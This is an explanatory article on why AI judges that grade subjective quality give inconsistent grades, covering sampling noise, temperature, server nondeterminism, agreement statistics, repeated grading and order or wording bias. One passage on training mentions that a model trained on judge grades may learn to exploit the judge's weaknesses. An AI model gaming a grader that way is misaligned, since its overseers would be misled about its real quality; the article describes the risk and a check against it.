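# Inconsistent grades from AI judges of subjective quality

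## How a model is used to grade quality

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of another AI system, a practice usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". A developer gives the model instructions, a question and the response to it, and the model returns a grade. Developers use judges mainly for qualities that an ordinary program cannot measure, such as whether a response is helpful, clear or good overall. Judges are cheaper and faster than human graders, but they are inconsistent. The same response may get a different grade if it is graded again, if the instructions are reworded, or if another model is the judge. As a result, a team that looks only at the average grade can see an improvement that isn't real or discard a system that was good enough.

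The practice took its present form in 2023. Until then, developers who wanted an automatic score for open-ended text mostly measured how much wording a response shared with a reference text, which works poorly when many different responses would be acceptable. Human grading was the standard, but it was slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could replace human graders. In one of their examples, two models correctly answered a multiple-choice question about central-bank bond purchases, so an answer key could not separate them. Asked next for three examples of how this affects daily life, one model repeated three times, in slightly different words, that the money supply would increase. The other explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment, and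 GPT-4 preferred its answer. Over 80 such two-part questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons without ties, while two experts agreed on 81%.

### The set-up and its formats

A judge receives a question, the response to grade, a rubric (the written grading criteria), and sometimes a reference answer. The developer usually writes the rubric once, with blank slots that software fills in for each question and response. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a grading service the company is retiring, describes a judge that returns a number and a list of reasoning steps. The service clips numbers to the permitted range and records 0 if the judge returns something other than a number. On a scale from 0 to 1, a formatting error therefore counts as the lowest possible grade in the average.

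Rubrics range from many pages to almost nothing. In a sample from Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI graders*, the judge's instructions are to rate quality from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect and 0 means completely wrong. The pass mark is 0.7, but the instructions don't explain how an answer that scores 0.7 differs from one that scores 0.6 and fails.

A judge's task is much narrower when it has a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. When GPT-4 first solved each problem on its own and the prompt included that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. A reply to an annoyed customer seldom has such a reference, because many quite different replies would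 be good.

Grades come in three formats. The first is a number on a scale, such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. This format needs only one grading per response, so it takes the least work to track a system over time. Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss small differences between two responses, and that the numbers are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes.

In pass-or-fail grading, the developer can ask for one verdict or split the task into many small checks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, describes GDP.pdf, a test of document reasoning with 1,275 criteria written by experts. The test's headline score credits a task only when the response meets every criterion for that task, so one mistaken grade is enough to fail a good response.

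In the remaining format, the judge chooses between two responses, usually with a tie allowed. This works well when the differences are small, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 systems to 190 for 20. The result is also only relative, so a preference between two bad responses looks the same as a preference between two good ones.

### What the grades decide

Teams now use judge grades to help make decisions that people used to make by reading the outputs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends running automated tests on every change to an AI agent and every upgrade of its underlying model, before users see the result. In one of its examples, Descript, which has a video-editing agent, moved from manual grading to model judges that use criteria from its product team and are periodically checked by people. A team may then decide whether to adopt a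 prompt change or ship a release based on a change in the judge's average grade.

Public rankings depend on judges too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares the files that models produce for 220 work tasks, and the company converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations measure and compare AI.

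Developers also use grades to train models. *FairJudge* (2026) lists preference-based alignment (training a model towards preferred responses) alongside evaluation as a use of judges. In the fine-tuning that OpenAI documents, the grade is the reward that training tries to increase. Training on grades adds the risk that the model will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. To check for this, OpenAI suggests comparing the judge's grades with those of human experts, because a model that has found a loophole will score high with the judge and poorly with the experts.

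### Checkable and subjective qualities

Whether a piece of code runs is a checkable property, because two developers who run it and its tests should get the same result. The quality of a support reply is subjective. Anthropic's sample test for a support agent includes both kinds of property. In the test, a frustrated customer wants a refund. Ordinary software checks the database to see whether the ticket is closed and the refund has gone through. A judge then grades whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

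The developer makes every decision for the database check in advance, but a criterion like "showed empathy" leaves most decisions to the judge. The judge has to decide whether one apologetic sentence is enough, and whether a stock apology counts for or against. A numerical scale adds more decisions, such as how far a warm tone makes up for a missing detail, and where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. *Reliability*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on measurement in AI evaluation, adds that the steps of such a scale may be unequal, so that the distance from poor to fair differs from the distance from good to excellent. Averaging the grades treats the steps as equal.

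When a rubric leaves something unspecified, the judge has to decide it, and may decide differently on the next reply. Anthropic therefore advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments. Better wording helps only up to a point, because some replies could reasonably receive more than one grade under any rubric a team is likely to write.

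Grading can also go wrong when answers are checkable. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test with largely checkable answers. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a check that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, and the score rose to 95% after repairs and a less restrictive set-up for the agent. A person could find the faulty check by reading the code and fix it permanently, but no comparable code records how an AI judge interprets "empathy".

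### Should the team ship?

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer support emails. The team has written a new prompt, the standing instructions the model follows, and wants to know whether the replies have improved. It runs the old and new prompts on the same 200 customer questions and has a judge grade each reply from 1 to 5. The old prompt's replies average 4.00 and the new prompt's average 4.10. The team now has to decide whether to ship the new prompt.

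Over 200 replies, a gap of 0.10 in the average grade is a difference of 20 points in total, 820 against 800. The gap would appear if 20 replies moved from 4 to 5 and the other 180 grades stayed the same. The team needs to know where those 20 points came from.

Some of these inconsistencies may be noise, meaning unpredictable variation from one grading to the next. For example, a judge might give a reply about a late parcel a 4 and, an hour later with nothing changed, give it a 3. Averaging partly cancels this noise. If the noise in each grade is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average over 200 replies has a standard deviation of only 0.5/√200, or about 0.035 points.

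Bias is error that pushes grades the same way each time, so it does not cancel out over many grades. If the judge gives long replies higher grades and the new prompt produces longer replies, the whole gain could come from length. A bias that affects both prompts equally does less damage. For example, some judges are generous and give 4s and 5s where another would give 2s and 3s. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that this changes the level of the scores but not the ranking. Generosity therefore matters to a team that ships anything above 4.0, but a team comparing two prompts can mostly ignore it until so many replies reach 5 that the scale has no room to show an improvement.

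Shared error, which is less familiar and easy to overlook, affects all items graded in one set-up. Say the team graded the old prompt's replies in March and the new prompt's in April, and the provider updated the judge model in between. If the updated judge gives grades a tenth of a point higher on average, grading 2,000 replies instead of 200 would not reduce that error. Nobody could have predicted its direction, since the next update might lower grades, but within the April batch it looks the same as a real improvement. The team could detect it by having the April judge grade the March replies again. Anthropic describes a similar problem in test environments, where several trials that fail because the machine ran short of memory are not independent evidence about the agent.

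Repeatability is how far a judge agrees with itself when it grades the same item again in the same set-up. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) calls this self-reliability and reports that it was low in several of the judges tested. Validity is how far the grades measure the quality they are meant to measure, here whether the replies serve customers well. A judge can be repeatable without being valid. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the example of a judge that always prefers the first of two responses, and so would repeat its verdicts whatever the responses contained.

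The average of 200 grades can be steady and informative even if the individual grades are not repeatable, provided that their errors are independent and not biased in one direction. The textbook view, which the Stanford chapter shares, is that a measurement must be repeatable to be valid. This is right for the grade of a single reply but too strict for an average.

The team can make two mistakes. It can ship the new prompt in the belief that the replies have improved when they haven't. This is false confidence, which means believing, on the basis of judge grades, that a system or a change is better than the evidence supports. The team can also drop a prompt that really is better, because 0.10 looks small or because someone noticed that the grades vary and concluded that they mean nothing. This is unnecessary pessimism, which can concern a system, a change or the judge itself. If the team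 requires a gap of 0.30 before it ships anything, it will make the first mistake less often but reject more real improvements.

### Agreement and luck

A team measures how repeatable a judge is by comparing its first and second gradings of the same items, and how valid it is by comparing its grades with people's grades for the same items. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the two sets of grades match. It can be badly misleading because some matches happen by chance.

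Suppose the support team switches to pass or fail, and two raters independently assign labels at random, with 95% of them "pass". Both will pass a reply with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and both will fail it with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so they agree 90.5% of the time without reading anything. Haldar and Hockenmaier use this case to show that an observed agreement of 90%, which sounds high, can be worse than chance. If each rater fails 10 of the 200 replies and they agree on 180, they disagree on the other 20, so there is no reply that both of them failed.

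Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the most common form of chance-corrected agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if they labelled at random, each keeping their own frequencies of "pass" and "fail". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. In the case above it is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. The table shows the same two raters, who fail 10 replies each, agreeing on progressively more of the failures. The last column gives kappa for the same raw agreement when each rater passes half of the replies, which makes chance agreement 50%.

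| Replies that both raters fail | Raw agreement | Kappa, 95% of labels "pass" | Kappa, 50% of labels "pass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A judge that passed every reply would agree with a human rater on 95% of this test set, and its kappa would be 0. When failures are rare, however, kappa depends on only a few items. If the raters agreed on six failures instead of five, kappa would rise from 0.47 to 0.58, so a team should not read much into a small change.

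Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of raters or repeated gradings. It works when some grades are missing, and it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The intraclass correlation is used for numerical grades. It measures how much of their total variation comes from real differences between the items, and the rest comes from disagreement between gradings.

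None of these coefficients can detect an error that both sets of grades share. Two judges that both favour long replies will agree very well, so Stanford AIMS Lab recommends checking judges against human grades.

Correcting the 85% agreement from 2023 for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.70, since Zheng and colleagues put chance agreement at 50% for comparisons without ties. With ties counted, GPT-4 matched the experts on 66% of comparisons, against 33% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.49. The experts matched each other on 63%, or about 0.45. These kappas are approximate because the calculation assumes that every verdict is equally common. GPT-4 still agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with one another, but the experts' own agreement was modest.

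Newer judges get similar results on the same questions. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models, including several released in 2026, and found raw agreement with people between 79% and 85% and kappa between 0.38 and 0.51. Part of the gap between the two measures probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. Where experts agree with each other only moderately, even an excellent judge is unlikely to agree much more closely with any one expert's labels.

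## Random variation when the same response is graded again

A judge may give the reply about a late parcel a 4 the first time and a 3 the second. Some of this variation is deliberate, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. The rest comes from the computers that run the model, and it remains after a developer turns off the random word choice.

### Sampling and written reasoning

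A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. When the judge is about to write the grade, it might give "4" a probability of 60% and "3" a probability of 40%. Two gradings of the same response will then differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though the probabilities are the same each time.

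Developers control the amount of chance with a setting called temperature. The software divides the scores by the temperature before it converts them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, and a temperature of 0.5 turns the 60/40 split into roughly 69/31, so that two gradings differ 43% of the time. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so in principle the reply gets a 4 every time. Repeated grading then no longer shows how uncertain the judge is, because a judge split 51 to 49 between two grades is as consistent as one split 99 to 1.

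Many judges write an explanation before they give the grade, which adds more room for random variation. The model computes each word from the text so far, including the words it has already sampled, so an early difference can change the rest of the explanation. One explanation might begin with the apology in the parcel reply and go on to praise its tone, while another might begin with the missing delivery date and go on to list other omissions. The explanation then largely determines the grade.

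In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had AI judges grade responses from 1 to 9, with and without writing a brief explanation first, and recorded the probability of each possible grade. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known better response, GPT-4o's grade distribution had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one, after rescaling the grades to run from 0 to 1. The smaller figure describes the spread of grades after one particular explanation. It doesn't necessarily mean greater certainty, because a different explanation could lead to an equally narrow range around a different grade.

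Asking for step-by-step reasoning does not reliably make a judge's grades repeatable. When Haldar and Hockenmaier tried it on the most consistent of their three judges, Krippendorff's alpha between repeated gradings fell from 0.788 to 0.780. Adding ten worked examples to the instructions had the same effect.

Chance rarely changes the grade of a response that is clearly good or clearly bad. If the judge puts 99% of the probability on one grade, two gradings differ only about 2% of the time. Grades vary mostly on borderline responses, where small differences in the judge's wording can change the grade. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) found this pattern when five models graded answers from a company's chatbot, ten times each. At temperature 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave most answers the top score for accuracy in every run, but for a few it alternated between 1 and 0, the two ends of the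 scale.

### How often verdicts change

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each of three judges three times over the same material at a temperature of 0.6. The judges were models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B. On the SummaC dataset, they decided whether each of about 5,200 summaries was factually consistent with its source article. On SummEval, they graded summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They also compared 761 pairs of conversations from MT-Bench, a set of questions that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, and picked the better conversation in each pair or declared a tie.

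| Judge | Alpha between runs, SummaC | Alpha between runs, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement, and no judge reached it on either set. On SummEval, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 repeated their grades for coherence and consistency fairly well, but all three judges had low alphas for fluency. This may partly be due to how alpha is calculated. If nearly all the summaries are fluent, most of the grades will be the same, and a few changed grades can lower alpha sharply, as rare failures do with kappa.

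Qwen3's verdicts varied less than an alpha of 0.56 might suggest. It gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of the MT-Bench pairs. If it split two to one on each of the other 38.7%, a third of the verdicts on those pairs differed from the majority, which is about 13% of all verdicts. This is the flip rate, the share of repeated gradings of an item that differ from its most common verdict. The flip rate is somewhat higher if any pairs received three different verdicts.

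In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured flip rates with many more repetitions and found nearly the same rate. The study used 29 questions from ten categories, including writing, coding and ethics, each with one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1. They also graded each response separately 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

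The mean flip rate was 13.6% across the two judges, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on 8 of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10. But each judge also had 8 questions with a flip rate above 20%. The highest was 56%, meaning that the most common verdict on that question received only 44% of the votes. This is possible because the judges could also call a tie, which counts as a third verdict. Using the mean as the chance of a flip on every question would therefore overestimate the risk for most questions and underestimate it for the rest.

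When the judges graded each response separately, they gave the two responses to a question almost the same score, with an average gap of 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Across the 29 questions, neither GPT-4o-mini's responses nor GPT-4o's scored significantly higher. A single grade typically differed from that response's average by about 0.6 points. Yet when the judges compared the same responses directly, they usually named a winner. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can make a weak or non-existent preference look clear.

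That is convincing for the questions on which the verdict kept changing, but less so where a judge chose the same response 50 times out of 50. The responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so close to the top of the scale that separate grades may miss a difference that a direct comparison would detect. A steady preference could also come from a bias, so the team can't tell from repetition alone whether the preferred response is better.

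The high average grades also affect Yagubyan's finding that 44.7% of the variation in the separate grades was noise. That share depends on both how erratic the judge is and how much the responses differ in quality. If the same judge graded a mixture of excellent and terrible responses, the noise would be the same size but a much smaller share of the total variation.

Both studies probably overstate the noise a team would see with a strong current judge on ordinary material. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025. Yagubyan tested two small models from one company on pairs chosen to be close, and randomized the order of the two responses for each grading. A judge that always preferred the first response would then flip about half the time, even with no randomness of its own, so some of the 13.6% may be an effect of order.

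### Why temperature zero is not enough

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random variation from sampling, but the same request can still produce different text. The AI company Thinking Machines traced the main cause to the way servers process many users' requests together (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025).

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round, and the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to a 1 followed by 20 zeros and then subtracting the large number gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A language model computes many sums for every token, and the server divides each large sum among many processor cores. The fastest way to divide the work depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is handling together.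 When other people's requests change the batch size, the additions happen in a different order and the model's scores shift very slightly.

A server would give the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a single customer can't control what others send, so the same request can get different results. Engineers had often attributed this variation to processor cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines showed that this isn't the main cause, since repeating one large matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

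These shifts usually have no visible effect, because the most likely token remains the most likely. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny shift can reverse their order, and all the text that follows may differ. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

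Thinking Machines then replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, even after some optimisation.

A near-tie can change the output at only one point when a judge returns just a grade, but at hundreds of points when it first writes a long explanation. Many of these changes are harmless, as the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace would be, so the number of different texts is a poor measure of how often the grade changes. Finding that out requires looking at judges directly.

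Yagubyan repeated the comparisons ten times at temperature 0. The flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the servers. If the order of the responses still varied between gradings, as in the main experiment, order may account for some of them.

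Lau's results also differed between models. The five judges graded each chatbot answer from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, at temperatures 0 and 1. Lowering the temperature to 0 almost eliminated the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and clearly reduced it for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but hardly reduced it for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Completeness scores generally varied the most. A judge grading completeness has to decide how much information the user needed, which is more open to interpretation than whether the answer addressed the question.

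Some judges are very consistent at temperature 0. Norman and colleagues had judges compare the same pairs of responses three to five times at this setting, with caching disabled so that the software could not return a stored answer. Alpha between runs was at least 0.95 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 8B, both released in April 2025. The larger Qwen3-32B reached only 0.56 on MT-Bench in Haldar and Hockenmaier's study, but at a temperature of 0.6. The difference in temperature may explain much of the gap, but we can't tell how much because the two studies used different models.

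### When near-ties turn into different rankings

High repeatability on pairs doesn't guarantee that a judge will repeat a longer ranking. Zhu and Zhang (2026) found this in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* while preparing to test whether a model could tell from a partly finished solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. Before starting, they set the level of repeatability their judge had to reach, and the judge fell short twice.

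In the first test, the judge ran at temperature 0 and estimated the probability that each of four solutions to a problem would turn out correct. Zhu and Zhang ranked the solutions by these estimates, then repeated the procedure. They compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.40, below the 0.90 they had required.

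The median change in the estimates was only 0.007, well within the permitted 0.03. The ranking failed because the four solutions were either all right or all wrong in about 84% of the problems, which left almost nothing to rank. The closest two estimates in a typical group differed by about 0.0000000003, so even a tiny change could swap them, and a ranking does not distinguish such a swap from a real reversal.

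The second test used a judge that ranked ten solutions. Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests again at least 24 hours after the first run. They had required 99% of the rankings to be identical, but only 78% were. However, the judge's first choice stayed the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by a swap between two neighbouring solutions.

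To test whether overnight changes by the provider caused the variation, Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. The median agreement between two runs was 80.5% on the same day and 80.0% across days, so waiting overnight made no measurable difference. A second round over five days gave nearly the same result. They then tried four providers, and median agreement ranged from 74% to 88%.

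The technical information that providers return with each response was of little help. One provider supplied a detailed identifier for its server configuration, which never changed during the test, yet two runs agreed on only 88% of the rankings. Another provider did not accept a temperature of 0.

Zhu and Zhang also tested a model on a dedicated server, using software designed to make results independent of batch size. With no other traffic, 1.28% of the rankings differed from run to run. With eight other streams of requests running at the same time, 10.75% differed, or 8.4 times as many.

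This conflicts somewhat with the 1,000 identical texts that Thinking Machines obtained with a similar fix. The two teams used different software versions, models and tasks, and Zhu and Zhang tested only one set-up. Zhu and Zhang's result shows that load can produce about as much variation as is found in the commercial services, but they acknowledge that it doesn't prove load causes the variation there.

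These figures come from a very demanding case. Zhu and Zhang point out that their task design created the near-ties, and that a judge comparing clearly different responses may not behave this way. None of the repeat-run studies covers models released in late 2026, so the repeatability of the newest judges is unknown.

### Grading each item several times

One way to reduce this noise is to grade each response several times and average the grades. If the noise in each grading is independent with variance σ², the average of k gradings has variance σ²/k. For example, if a single grade has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average of four grades has a standard deviation of 0.25 points, and the average of sixteen has one of 0.125.

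This helps a great deal with a single reply but often much less with the average over a test set, where the noise already partly cancels across replies. The average also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. If n is the number of questions, σ_items the standard deviation of true quality between replies and σ_noise that of the judge's noise, the uncertainty of the average is:

standard error = √((σ_items² + σ_noise²/k) / n)

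Suppose the quality of the support team's replies has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Over 200 questions graded once, the standard error is 0.067. Grading each reply four times reduces it only to 0.059 and takes 600 extra gradings. Grading 400 questions once reduces it to 0.047 and takes 200 extra gradings. To estimate a system's average quality, a team will usually gain more from new questions than from regrading old ones. Regrading is more useful when the verdict on each item matters, for example when a single failed check blocks a release.

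Even when grading is repeated, the remaining noise may be as large as the differences a team wants to detect. In a test for *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini graded 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, which was narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the typical gap between models next to each other in the ranking.

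When the judge gives verdicts instead of numbers, a majority vote can take the place of averaging. If each grading has an 86% chance of producing the judge's usual verdict, a majority of three will produce it with probability 0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14, or about 95%. The table shows how this changes with how consistent the judge is, assuming two possible verdicts and independent votes.

| Chance that one grading gives the usual verdict | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
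|---|---|---|
| 96% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 86% | 94.7% | 99.8% |
| 76% | 85.5% | 97.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated grades gives a stable result after a few votes if the judge was already fairly consistent on that item, but takes more votes the less consistent it was. When the judge is evenly split between two grades, the majority is as random as a single vote, no matter how many votes are taken.

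In Yagubyan's data, additional gradings improved agreement more slowly than the 86% row would suggest. A single grading matched the majority of all 50 in 86.6% of cases, but it took 3 gradings to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. This is because 86.6% is an average over very different questions. One grading was enough for questions that were graded consistently, so most of the remaining errors were on questions close to an even split. On the 15 questions with flip rates of at least 10%, it took 15 gradings to match the majority of all 50 in 90% of cases, and more than 50 to reach 95%. For the most evenly split questions, another set of 50 gradings could easily have produced a different majority.

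Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the votes with human labels, which is a more useful test. The table gives each judge's balanced accuracy on SummaC, meaning the average of its accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | One sampled grading | Majority of three | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
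| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Taking the majority vote of three runs improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the majority vote was also more accurate than the best of the three runs, so the gain didn't come only from avoiding an unlucky run. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching off sampling makes a judge less accurate. The evidence for this is weaker, because the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the standard deviations between ordinary runs, which were 0.32 for Qwen3, 0.50 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.06 for Llama 3.1.

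Still, the table gives reason not to treat temperature 0 as a substitute for voting. At temperature 0, the judge follows more or less the same reasoning each time it grades an item, so its votes are nearly identical. Votes at a higher temperature draw on several lines of reasoning, and the majority verdict may differ from the one given at temperature 0.

Repeated grading can also stabilise a ranking if the judge's order is already fairly steady. Zhu and Zhang simulated this for the judge that ranked ten solutions. They combined several rankings by awarding points for each position and adding them up. Two combined rankings were identical 94% of the time when each was built from three gradings, and 98% of the time when each was built from five.

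The result was very different for the four nearly tied solutions. Even with 500 simulated judgments per estimate, or 748,000 in total, the median rank correlation reached only 0.57, and none of 500 simulated repetitions met the required 0.90. In a third of the groups, at least two solutions had exactly the same estimate, so no amount of sampling can rank them meaningfully.

### Using the grade probabilities

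The model computes a probability for each possible grade, and grading repeatedly is a slow way to estimate those probabilities. If the provider makes them available, a team can calculate the average grade from a single request by multiplying each possible grade by its probability and adding the results. In the parcel example, 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 gives 3.6, which contains more information than the 4 that the judge would return at temperature 0. If the judge gives the grade without an explanation, the average of many sampled grades would also approach 3.6.

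Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two short stories graded from 1 to 5. The most likely grade for both was 5, but the first had the higher average, 3.84 compared with 3.31, because the judge gave more probability to low grades for the second.

They tested four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, both by grading responses separately and by comparing them directly. The average predicted the human preference more accurately than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o graded RewardBench responses separately and without an explanation, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.0%. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. Most of the gain came from ties. The most likely grade was the same for both responses in 17% of GPT-4o's pairs, and on those pairs the average was still 72% accurate.

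The average was less useful after a written explanation, because the explanation had already pushed most of the probability onto one grade. With explanations, GPT-4o's gain on the same task fell from 4.0 points to 2.3. For judges that graded responses with numbers, the average worked better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. But when Prometheus 2, a small model trained for grading, had to choose directly between two MT-Bench responses, removing the explanation reduced its accuracy from 75.4% to 33.4%.

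An average grade should also be less affected by the small numerical shifts on shared servers. When two grades are almost tied, such a shift can change the most likely grade from 4 to 3 but will move the average only slightly. In Zhu and Zhang's first test, the probability estimates stayed nearly constant while the rankings based on them changed greatly. The team loses this advantage if it ranks the averages and treats every tiny gap as a real difference.

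### What repetition recovers

Repeated grading brings a team closer to the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. Yagubyan's 95% target is for agreement with the judge's own 50-vote majority, so a judge could reach it while disagreeing with every human reader. Llama 3.1's accuracy varied the most from run to run among Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges, and after voting it was only 11 points better than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 8B repeated their verdicts reliably in Norman and colleagues' tests, but both were strongly biased by a response's position.

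Voting can make grades less accurate on items the judge tends to misread. A majority of 11 gradings is correct 75% of the time if each grading has a 60% chance of being correct, but only 25% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Repeated votes on a misread item will also agree with each other more often than single gradings did, so the judge will seem more consistent and the team may trust it more, even though its verdict on that item has become less accurate.

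## Variation caused by order, wording, scale and judge version

A grade can also change for reasons unrelated to the response's quality. The reply about the late parcel may get a different grade if it swaps places with the response it is compared with, if the rubric says "clear" instead of "understandable", or if the provider updates the judge model.

Rerunning an unchanged set-up cannot reveal this variation, because every rerun has the same order, wording and model. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. Judges graded each item twice under each of two wordings of the same instruction. The table shows how often five of the judges gave identical grades when rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5.

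| Judge | Same wording twice | Two different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 66.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 99.8% | 79.2% |
| Mistral Medium | 97.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 96.8% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% |

Llama 3 8B gave the same grades each time it was rerun with the same wording, but a third of its grades changed when the wording changed. It was the least consistent of the five judges across wordings, though a team that only reran the judges would have rated it the most consistent. Voting over repeated gradings wouldn't help, because all the votes use the same wording and can share the same error.

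### Order of the two responses

When an AI judge compares two responses, it computes its verdict from the whole text, including their order, so a response may have a slightly better chance of winning in one position than in the other. This rarely matters when one response is clearly better, but it can decide a close comparison.

A swap test measures the effect of order by having the judge compare the same pair of responses twice, once in each order. If the judge chooses the same response both times, the order made no difference. If it chooses the response in the same position both times, its verdict depended on the order.

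Some verdicts would change even if the same prompt were repeated exactly. To isolate the effect of order, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent the original prompts twice and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced. Over 439 pairs, swapping the order accounted for changes in at most 6 in 100 verdicts for each of five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For two older judges, it accounted for changes in 37 in 100 verdicts (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 21 in 100 (GPT-4o).

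Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. Six of them repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts, but order still biased all eight. For one model, swapping the order changed 24 in 100 verdicts beyond the baseline.

Order also matters much more when the responses are nearly equal. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarised 200 newspaper articles, keeping each summary to about a tenth of the article's length. Four judges then picked the better summary in each pair, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most stable combination of judge and prompt layout, and on 53% for the least stable. Some of these reversals may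 be noise, because two of the judges could give different verdicts on the same prompt.

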